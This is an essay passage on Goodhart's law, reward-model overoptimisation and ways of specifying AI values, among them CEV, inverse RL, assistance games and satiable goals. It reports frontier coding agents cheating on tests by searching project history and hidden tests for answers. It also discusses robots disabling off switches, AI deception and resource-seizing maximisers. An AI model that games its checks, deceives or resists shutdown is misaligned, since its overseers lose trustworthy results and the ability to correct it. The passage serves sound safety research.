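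*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional variant as the easiest to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. The correction replaces each score with the average u of options that have that score. When the errors are normal and have the same spread as u, this halves every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. With the heavy-tailed errors in the table, it favours options that score about 3. But the correction requires knowing how the errors are distributed, and extremal failures occur where nobody has observed the errors.

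How an agent reaches a high score can matter as well as the score itself. In a small simulation, researchers trained a neural network on 50 sampled points to act as a proxy for a randomly generated utility function. When they moved outcomes uphill on the proxy, those outcomes had lower true utility than random outcomes with the same proxy score. When they trained the proxy to match the true function's slopes instead of its values, the optimised outcomes had higher true utility than the random ones.

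### From benign to catastrophic

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model optimisation as keeping only options whose û exceeds a threshold, and then raising the threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the model to errors that depend on u. Together with the results of Kwa and colleagues, their work gives these regimes:

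| Regime | Average u as the threshold rises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Rises towards its maximum | u and X normal and independent |
| Weak | Levels off below its maximum | u spread evenly from 0 to 1, exponential errors |
| Strong | Eventually falls | u spread evenly from 0 to 1, power-law errors |
| Catastrophic | Returns to the average without optimisation | Light-tailed u, independent errors with a much heavier tail |
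| Infinite | Falls without limit | Errors with the heaviest tail where u is worst |

The regimes overlap, and authors define them slightly differently. In the power-law example, average u rises, falls sharply and ends where it began, so the example counts as both strong and catastrophic. But Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for cases where average u falls to its minimum. In the benign regime, û gradually loses its correlation with u among the top scorers, but their average u keeps rising.

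Exponential errors produce the weak regime because, once the threshold is high enough, raising it by another point reduces every option's chance of passing by the same factor, so the mixture of good and bad options that pass stays the same. With power-law errors, raising the threshold reduces the chance of passing by a smaller proportion for bad options, which need larger errors to pass, so the share of bad options among those that pass increases.

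"Catastrophic" has a milder meaning here than in the work of Marklund and colleagues. It means only that optimisation eventually does no better than the average of the starting distribution. That average may be quite acceptable if the options are answers from a competent language model, but it is almost worthless if they are all the possible arrangements of matter.

Strong optimisation of û can do harm even when û and u are highly correlated overall. For some heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49% can do harm. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits depend on the distributions of u and the errors. In another of their examples, where both follow power laws, harm begins only when selection is stricter than about one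 in four million. If u has a heavier tail than the errors, û becomes an excellent guide among the top scorers, because a few options really are enormously better than the rest and most extreme scores belong to them.

Outside the infinite regime, all of these results assume that errors are independent of u. That assumption is doubtful, and dropping it can change the result in either direction. Suppose u and the error X are normal with variances a and b and covariance c. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if a is larger than b, average u eventually rises by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) for each point of û. In their other main example, heavy-tailed errors tend to be largest where u is low, and average u falls to zero. With lighter-tailed errors in that example, it falls faster.

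Kwa and colleagues describe a case where optimisation stops working even though the tails are light. In their example, u is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Scores equal u when u is below −1 or above 1, but otherwise have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre options with large positive errors, so average u among the top scorers can't keep rising.

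Dependence also arises when a system changes the people who judge it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a content recommender whose designers underestimated how much past recommendations shape users' tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designers' measure correlated at 0.8 with true satisfaction. The highest true satisfaction score was 56,539, but the version that scored highest on the designers' measure had a true score of only 986.

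### Why a KL penalty doesn't rescue a heavy-tailed proxy

Developers often subtract from the proxy score a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the trained model's behaviour and the starting model's, hoping that the proxy is accurate enough near the starting point. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy score has a heavy tail under the starting model, some behaviour can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model.

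The method is to produce an enormous score very rarely. Suppose the chance of a score above t under the starting model is 1/t³, and the aim is to raise an agent's average score by at least 10. The agent can do this by raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%, which requires about 0.15 nats of KL divergence (a nat is 1.44 bits). Alternatively, it can raise the chance of a score above a million from one in 10^18 to one in 100,000, which requires only 0.0003 nats. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require 50 nats.

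If u has a light tail, a tiny KL divergence also means that average u hardly changes. The penalty is then almost zero and the average proxy score is enormous, but people are hardly better off. By contrast, if u and the errors are independent and light-tailed and u has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises average u without bound.

The theorem proves that such behaviour exists and scores highly, but not that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, which are networks trained on comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. The scores of 16,000 ordinary answers from a language model looked roughly normal. A deliberate search for high-scoring text found only unlikely strings with modest scores. Producing the best of them 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by about 0.02.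 The search covered a tiny part of all possible text, so it doesn't rule out heavier tails at higher scores.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Even if reward models have light tails, optimising them can do harm. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022. Because human judgements were too expensive to collect in large numbers, they replaced u with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels.

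They optimised each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the training process adjusts the language model itself to earn higher proxy scores. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fit the gold scores well:

- for best-of-n sampling, d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d)

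The number α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) in best-of-n sampling and at d = e^(α/β − 1) in reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their peaks were higher and came later. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all proxy sizes. With α fixed, the formula implies that reducing β from α/2 to α/3 moves the peak from about 7 nats to about 55 and makes it 80% higher. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

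One of the questions was what is full of holes but still holds water. With a choice of 10 answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 answers, it picked a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. However, single questions don't follow the average curve closely. With 30,000 answers, the proxy picked an answer about potholes that had a gold score of 0.55.

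If the errors had been normal and independent of u, the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, while Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on u. The explanations are compatible, because answers unlike the training examples may be both worse and harder to score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

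*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates the useful amount of optimisation to the amount of data. Its experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with up to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in gold score grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. This law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

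In a model where the values of answers are independent and normally distributed, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about any others, so even a perfect choice among those answers can beat the average by only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations. If all the answers were relevant to every prompt, increasing the data a hundredfold, from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000, would raise the useful KL budget only from about 9 nats to 13 and the largest possible gain by only about a quarter.

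A proxy's accuracy on ordinary examples poorly predicts how well it withstands optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge stories, then trained other models to write stories the judges preferred. At every size, judges that reasoned before deciding agreed with a gold judge more often than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writers trained with the judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge.

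In one experiment, a writer trained by a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501. By then, a writer trained by the same kind of judge, one that had received no special training, had a rating of 542. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning may not explain the difference. A follow-up with another gold judge was inconclusive. The gold judge also agreed with readers' votes on only 79% of story pairs. All of these experiments measure the gap between two models, but the gold model also differs from what people want.

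### Reward hacking in frontier models

Coding agents provide evidence from real tasks. A common proxy for good code is whether it passes a set of tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that automatic checks leave a gap because they cover only the final result and not how the model reached it. Reward hacking means exploiting such a gap to get a high score without doing the intended task.

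In May 2026, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reported reward hacking rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games so that software could detect when a model used one. A model's behaviour with one type of loophole didn't predict its behaviour with another, so a rate of zero on one benchmark is weak evidence that a model won't exploit loopholes in other tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) extends the method to 89 coding environments.

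*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested frontier coding models in November 2026 on hard problems they had not seen, in an environment with extra protection against cheating. Nearly every model tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out. Some looked through the project's history for the official fix, recovered deleted data from version control, or searched the computer for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests. The study didn't include GPT or Qwen models.

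The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. The tail argument suggests one reason training might produce this pattern. Suppose that on an easy problem, 60% of attempts pass the tests through honest work and 1% pass through cheating, while on a hard problem, 0.1% pass through honest work and 1% through cheating. Cheating then accounts for about 2% of the passes on the easy problem and 91% on the hard one. Training that rewards every pass would mostly reinforce honest work on easy problems and cheating on hard ones. *Coding or Cheating?* likewise interprets the behaviour as a shortcut that models learned in training environments that leaked the answers.

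These studies show that capable models find the gaps in their proxies, but they count attempts to cheat and don't measure how true performance changes as optimisation increases. An increase in the proxy can also be useless rather than harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a prompt change that raised a model's score for explaining its decisions from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

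### Can anyone locate the breaking point?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. Their argument has four steps:

1. The proxy always differs from u, because people can't write their goals down completely, and training never achieves even the written objective exactly.
2. Nobody can write u down, so nobody can know the tail of the error.
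3. Avoiding the strong regime requires the error to have a thinner tail than u. This is unlikely, because the error can grow in any of the many directions the proxy leaves open.
4. The strong regime is therefore a "plausible default", and nobody can locate in advance the point where optimisation becomes harmful.

They add that capable agents tend to resist correction, so passing this point could lead to an irreversible loss of control.

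The third step is the weakest. An imperfect proxy doesn't have to fail under optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that an error does no harm if it is the same for every option. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. The number of directions in which an error can grow doesn't determine how often it becomes large. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested also appeared to have light tails. But the measured declines show that harm can occur without heavy tails, so rejecting this step doesn't make optimisation safe.

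The fourth step is right if "in advance" means before taking any measurements. With measurements, Gao and colleagues predicted a curve well beyond their data, and Aouad and colleagues give a rule for setting the KL budget from the amount of data. Both groups could consult their gold model at any time. Developers who can reliably check an agent's work and undo its mistakes can similarly stop when true performance starts to fall. Someone who must choose a function once, for an agent that may act irreversibly, can't rely on stopping in time. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

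A limit on optimisation is therefore justified as a precaution in the irreversible case, but it doesn't follow from the theorems alone. Suppose one more unit of optimisation adds 1 to u if it is safe and subtracts 1,000 from u if it passes the breaking point. The unit is worth adding only if the chance of passing that point is below about one in a thousand. Someone can follow this rule without knowing where the breaking point is, but they need some estimate of that chance. Someone who knew nothing about its location would have no reason to set the limit at one level instead of another.

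Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early, with a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity. Little evidence supports relying on capacity alone. When Gao and colleagues replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter one, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though they compared only these two sizes. Increasing the size of the reward model moved the peak much more, to a higher KL divergence.

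## Choosing the function by a procedure instead of writing it down

A designer who can't write down u may still be able to describe how to find it. The phrase "whatever I would want after thinking about it for a thousand years" is short, but it could settle questions its author has never considered. The agent would have to work out what the phrase refers to and then optimise that. *Indirect normativity*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo, uses its title as the name for approaches that specify an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Tarleton, 2010) recommends such an approach over programming a particular moral theory into a machine.

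This approach offers a way around the bound that Marklund and colleagues derived, because the designer doesn't have to supply billions of bits about u if the agent can find them in people's minds and behaviour. But if the procedure goes slightly wrong, the maximum of the function it produces could be as bad as any other proxy's.

### Idealised reflection

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with a man named Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would grant his request but not his "volition", because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends this idea to all of humanity. An AI would follow roughly these steps:

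1. Predict what people would want if they had more knowledge, thought faster, had more of the character they wish they had, and had developed further in each other's company.
2. Check how far to trust each prediction. Yudkowsky looks at its spread (how unpredictable the wish is), its muddle (how far it contradicts itself) and its distance (how hard it would be to explain to the person today).
3. Act where many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly.
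4. Let those wishes rewrite the procedure itself, or replace it with something else.

Agreement here depends on the strength and clarity of preferences as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, that may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Later in the same essay, he reclassifies these weighting rules as guesses about what would make a pleasant society, because they might make the starting procedure too hard to change.

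LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems: the procedure is extremely difficult to implement, and people's values may not converge. Yudkowsky's answer to the second is that if the predictions are too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. As long as the AI could recognise divergence, the result would then be no outcome rather than a bad one. Someone who only wants to avoid disaster could accept that, but anyone hoping for an improvement would be disappointed.

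The case is harder if several starting procedures each converge, but to different results. Yudkowsky accepts that this could happen and doesn't mind, as long as each result is a nice place to live. Here he asks only for an acceptable outcome rather than a unique best one. The designers' choice of procedure would still greatly influence which outcome people got.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tries to make such a goal precise. As the blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises the proposal, the designers define a mathematical model of one human brain and an environment in which it can reflect for centuries, and u is whatever utility function the brain settles on. Nobody has to run the model. The hope is that a capable AI could estimate u, much as a mathematician can estimate the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is also easy to define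 and very hard to compute.

The blog post objects that each technical choice in this definition is also a moral one. The designers must decide whose brain to model, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long, and even whether the model gets hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable, but knowing how it feels may be part of why they care about others. Such small differences could lead to very different functions after centuries of reflection. One reply is that the right answer may be so clear that almost any careful thinker would eventually reach it, but the post doesn't consider this certain enough to risk the future on.

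The definition could also let the AI influence its own utility function. If the simulated person tries to predict what the AI will do, the AI's behaviour could affect their verdict, so the AI would gain by steering them towards a function that is easy to maximise. One safeguard is to give the simulation no input from the AI and to have the person avoid reasoning about the AI in detail until they understand how to do so safely.

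Christiano claims only that the proposal was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal to meet a "not terrible" standard, meaning that pursuing it without restrictions wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences. He doesn't consider it an adequate solution. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, also from Christiano's writings, the idealised person rates the actions open to the AI now instead of whole worlds. A world may be so vast and strange that people would have to become very different to evaluate it, while present actions are more familiar. The person still needs to foresee an action's consequences about as well as the AI can.

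### Whether present values would endorse the result

Yudkowsky thinks something about even a very good future will horrify us. He imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists might welcome the end of slavery, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a mistake if it led to this.

This makes the result hard to check. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI. A judge who goes by present values may veto a good future because it is shocking, but one who ignores the shock may not catch a procedure that has gone wrong. A bad future could also look better than a good one, as with the siren worlds described earlier.

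Yudkowsky's notion of distance helps sort these cases. At a short distance, people would readily agree with the result once someone explained it, so their present values support it fairly directly. At a medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument. At a long distance, they wouldn't understand it at all, and could endorse it only by trusting the procedure. Yudkowsky says he could imagine handing the world to an incomprehensible volition, but would want a comprehensible reason for doing so.

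Some critics reject the ideal behind CEV. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) questions the assumption that a hypothetical, idealised state reflects human values more truly than the preferences people express now. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) doubts that it is useful to picture humanity as having a hidden common goal for an AI to discover. *Positive Alignment* (2026) keeps human flourishing as the aim but doesn't assume that it leads to one coherent endpoint. If these critics are right, CEV may shut down often or leave most questions open.

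*Position* (2026) accepts the move from actual to idealised wishes but objects that everything then depends on solving the whole extrapolation problem. If an agent concluded that idealised humanity would approve of some benevolent deception, it would deceive people. The paper proposes a fixed floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that not even extrapolated wishes could override, arguing that nearly any set of goals needs these to succeed. This floor rules out some bad results but doesn't determine which of the many futures that satisfy it to pursue. The paper leaves that choice to a plurality of human values.

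### Learning values from behaviour

An agent could infer what people want by watching what they do, instead of imagining how they would reflect. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward function from behaviour. They leave some ambiguity even if people act rationally apart from random noise. In a standard model, if someone picks cake over fruit 73% of the time, cake's long-run value to them is about 1 unit higher than fruit's. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices reveal only such differences. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general theorem that behaviour determines the reward function only up to an adjustment that depends on the person's situation and leaves their behaviour unchanged. Watching people in enough different environments can remove much of this ambiguity.

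Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a worse ambiguity remains when people may be irrational in unknown ways. To explain someone's behaviour, an agent needs a reward function and a "planner", the rule that turns the person's values into actions, mistakes included. Suppose Ann eats cake every evening. All of these pairs predict that perfectly:

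| Ann's planner | Ann's values | How an agent would help her |
|---|---|---|
| Picks what she values most | Cake above fruit | Bring more cake |
| Picks what she values least | Fruit above cake | Take the cake away |
| Picks cake whatever she values | Indifferent between them | No reason to do anything |
| Gives in to temptation at night | Health, and a little cake | Help her resist |

Observing more evenings of the same kind doesn't help, because every pair predicts them equally well. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the agent already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so no further observation could show which pair is correct.

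The possible loss is large. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether it should serve cake, and the right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. If it always serves cake, it may lose 2 compared with the right decision. If it tosses a coin, it averages 0, so its expected loss is 1 whichever decision is right. No strategy has a smaller worst-case expected loss, so the agent can't guarantee an expected loss below half of the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an existing theorem to show that the same limit holds in general.

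When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, but preferring the simplest doesn't help here. Any pair that explains Ann's behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour. The pair in the third row is nearly that short, since it adds only "and she values nothing". A believable account also has to describe her biases. If the third row needs 100 bits beyond the behaviour and the believable account needs 10,000, a rule that halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit makes the third row 2^9,900 times as probable.

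Simplicity also doesn't distinguish Ann's values from their exact opposite. If we take a believable pair of planner and values, reverse the sign of every value, and have the planner reverse it back, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by only a few instructions.

The sign-reversal argument requires only a reasonable programming language. The claim that believable accounts are longer is less certain, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. They support it by listing details such an account must contain, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to distort what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They also note that cultures and individuals disagree about which choices are irrational, and that even one person's view can change over time.

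People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", which don't come from observation alone. An agent would need some of these too, though perhaps only a few. For example, it might assume that people don't systematically choose what they value least, which would rule out the second row of the table.

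*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) suggests learning the planner from tasks where the rewards are known. If the agent is told that drivers want to avoid obstacles, it can infer something about their skill from the ones they hit, and use this to interpret their behaviour elsewhere. This is a practical way to supply normative assumptions, since someone has to state what the drivers wanted. It also assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes in the new tasks, which is doubtful for decisions about the distant future.

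Comparisons between answers have a related weakness. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that a 50–50 split between two answers may mean that they are equally good, or that the difference is large but hard to notice. Standard methods treat both cases as a small difference. Suppose A is truly worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, but people notice the flaw in C much more easily when they compare it with B than when they compare it with A:

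| Comparison | True difference | Share who choose the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 60% |
| A against C | 2 | 60% |
| B against C | 1 | 88% |

The majority is right every time, yet the standard method ranks B above A, because B's large win over C raises B's score. More comparisons of the same kind would reinforce the error. Xing also found cycles in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The cycles were too large to be sampling noise, and no single score per answer could reproduce them. Uneven attention would produce such cycles, though people's preferences might also be cyclic.

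Asking judges whether an answer passes a fixed threshold can supply some of the information that comparisons leave out. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes each answer by an average value and a spread, which comparisons alone can't determine, so it adds labels that show how often the answer passes each of two thresholds. If an answer exceeds 0 in 84% of judgements and 1 in half of them, and judgements are normally distributed, its average and standard deviation must both be 1. The labels fix the scale, but they can't correct for a flaw that nearly every judge overlooks.

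### Keeping the agent uncertain

If an agent can't be sure what people value, perhaps it should take that uncertainty into account when it acts. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* compares this to telling an AI that its goal is in a sealed envelope. The AI guesses that the goal is to make paperclips and starts making some. When a person says the guess is wrong, the AI stops, because the person knows more about what is in the envelope.

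An assistance game makes this idea precise. A person and an AI share one utility function, but only the person knows it, and the AI learns about it from what the person does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell use such a game in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. A robot that is certain of its goal has a reason to disable the switch unless the person is perfectly rational, while an uncertain robot can treat the person's decision as evidence about the goal.

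In one of Russell's examples, an assistant named Rob could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, and doing nothing is worth 0. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice accepts only if the booking has positive value to her. There is a 60% chance of this, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

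Asking loses its advantage as Rob learns. If Rob becomes sure that the booking is worth between 5 and 15, booking and asking are both worth 10. If Alice also mistakenly refuses one good booking in 20, asking is worth only 9.5. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) explains that the robot's best action depends on its uncertainty and on how rational the person is.

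An agent that has learned everything it can about u has no further reason to defer. This objection is called the problem of fully updated deference. The lack of deference is harmless if the agent has learned the right function, but an agent wrongly convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream may treat their request for chocolate as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also suggests that some uncertainty may remain whatever the agent observes, in which case the agent maximises an average over the functions it still considers possible.

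Suppose an agent has narrowed u down to two equally likely candidates, one that values wilderness and one that values cities:

| Use of the land | Wilderness candidate | City candidate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wilderness | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| All city | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Half of each | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Splitting the land has the highest average score, though neither candidate ranks it first. If a person could say which candidate is right, asking would raise the expected value from 7 to 10. If nothing the person does could distinguish the candidates, asking gains nothing, and the agent divides the land even if the person protests. That is a reasonable compromise if one of the candidates is right. But if people's real values score the split at −100 and the agent never considered those values, its uncertainty won't prevent that outcome.

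The average also depends on how the candidates' scales compare. Multiplying every score in the wilderness column by 10 doesn't change the preferences that candidate represents, but it raises the average for all wilderness to 50, compared with 38.5 for the split. The agent therefore needs a rule for comparing the scales, and observing choices doesn't provide one.

Defenders of assistance games reply that the objection is about the agent's beliefs. If an agent has the right candidate utility functions and the right model of human behaviour, it is doing what people want even when it no longer defers. This is a fair reply, but it returns the designer to the problem of inferring values. If the model of human values is badly specified, uncertainty alone won't give people the protection they hope to get from deference. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the dependence on a model of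 behaviour explicit, because what the robot should infer from an action depends on what the person would have done in other cases.

Researchers have made progress on solving the games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) solved complex assistance games that earlier work had treated as computationally intractable, and people rated the resulting assistant nearly as helpful as a human expert. The method needs a model that predicts how people respond. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a game repeated over many rounds, in which the assistant sees the person's action but not the preference behind it, and measures how well the two perform together. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* drops the assumption that both players can see the whole state of the world. That assumption matters for the off switch because a person who can't see what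 the agent is doing may not know when to switch it off.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes deference a separate goal that always outweighs performance, rather than a result of the agent's uncertainty. It proves that this ordering holds despite some errors in what the agent has learned. Such an agent would still have a reason to defer when it had nothing left to learn. The designers would have to specify deference well enough to withstand strong optimisation, which may be easier than specifying everything people value.

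Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell discussed on the podcast AXRP (2021), applies uncertainty to a function û that designers have already written. The agent treats û as evidence about u. It assumes that the designers chose û because it led to good behaviour in the situations they had in mind, and it considers every function that would have done the same there. Suppose they rewarded a robot for crossing grass and dirt quickly and never thought about lava. The written function may give lava no penalty, but the robot can infer that the missing penalty is little evidence of whether lava is harmless or terrible. If it thinks lava is as likely to be good as bad, however, the average is zero, and it may cross the lava to save a step. It needs some caution as well as uncertainty to avoid this.

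### Caution across the candidates

A cautious agent can judge each option by the candidate that scores it lowest. In the land example, the worst case is 0 for all wilderness, 0 for all city and 7 for the split, so the agent chooses the split. Suppose it then becomes 90% sure that the wilderness candidate is right. All wilderness now has a higher average score than the split, 9 to 7, but the cautious agent still splits the land.

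Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, apply this rule to the set of reward functions that fit the feedback equally well. They measure how much performance an agent could lose because the feedback can't distinguish these functions, and choose for the worst case among them. Their algorithm is for judging which of two strategies someone would prefer.

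Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter took the idea further in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent is uncertain about how the world works, including what produces its reward. It considers the most probable models and picks the plan with the highest expected reward under the worst of them. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a person. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent has only a small chance of causing a kind of event that has never happened before, even one its designers never listed as a danger. The proofs assume that the true model is among those the agent considers, and the idealised agent needs far more computing power than anyone has.

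Pessimism can't replace normative assumptions. If the candidates include both u and its exact opposite, options that u scores at 5 and −5 both have a worst case of −5. The agent will therefore prefer an option that u scores at 0, which avoids disaster but does nothing that matters to anyone. The agent can't become useful until something rules out the reversed function.

Armstrong argues in "All I know is Goodhart", a post from 2019, that an agent can use the knowledge that its proxy will fail under optimisation. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that û is right and gives the other 20% to one alternative:

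| Option | If û is right | If the alternative is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push û halfway | 5 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Push û to its maximum | 10 | −8 | 6.4 |

It would push û to the maximum. If its designers then tell it that doing so would leave people worse off than they are now, only the alternative is consistent with what they said, and it stops halfway. This improves its choice even though the designers haven't told it which good û neglects.

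*When Goodharting is optimal* argues that if designers expect the agent to choose badly even though it correctly maximises the average of its candidate functions, they must know something that those candidates and their probabilities don't reflect. They may suspect that the true function is one the agent considers unlikely, or one that is harder to satisfy than the others. In the second case, the agent may neglect the true function because the same effort raises an easier one much further. The post recommends giving the agent this knowledge, along with information about any diminishing returns, instead of simply telling it to try less hard.

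Warning an agent that its proxy omits something valuable may not be enough for it to find a good stopping point. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, u rose while the agent used up spare resources and fell once it began to take resources from beauty. The agent must therefore also know whether the omitted good competes for the same resources and how much of them is still unused.

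## Goals that can be fully met: bounded utility, satisficing and aspiration levels

An agent that can't tell where to stop might still be safe if its goal has a stopping point built in. Suppose a factory owner wants 100 paperclips and chooses a function that gives no credit for the 101st. Turning the planet into paperclips would then score no higher than running one machine for a morning, so the agent would seem to have no reason to do anything extreme. Designers can try to achieve this in three ways:

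| Design | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded function | n clips score n/(n + 1) | The score stays below 1, but every extra clip raises it |
| Satiable function | At least 100 clips score 1, fewer score 0 | The score reaches its maximum at an outcome the agent can bring about |
| Satisficer | The agent accepts any plan with an average score of at least 0.95 | The agent needn't look for the best plan |

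A bound alone doesn't make an agent stop. Under the bounded function in the table, 100 clips score 0.990 and 1,000 clips score 0.999, so an agent that can make more clips will make them. The bound only ensures that a tiny chance of an enormous number of clips can't outweigh everything else.

### A hundred paperclips

The satiable function is less safe than it looks. It gives the full score for 100 clips, but the agent chooses between plans, and no plan makes 100 clips completely certain. Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* that an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips could always give some probability to having false memories of making them. *Superintelligence 12*, an online discussion of the book, applies this to an agent that wants only ten paperclips. Once the agent seems to have made them, it always gains more by becoming more certain that there are ten than by stopping.

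Some illustrative figures show the effect:

| Plan | Chance of at least 100 clips | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Simple plan: make 100 clips, count them and stop | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| Checking plan: seize resources to check and recheck | 99.9999% | 0.999999 |

A maximiser prefers the checking plan, even for a gain of only 0.000999, because the function omits everything the plan would destroy. The owner would gladly accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of missing some paperclips to keep those things, so this is another case of omitted features.

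Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives a general condition for this behaviour. If for every plan there is another that scores higher but uses one more erg of energy, the agent will use all the energy it can reach. The entry's example is an AI that has to paint at least one car pink. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes it slightly more likely that at least one is pink, doing so is the AI's best plan.

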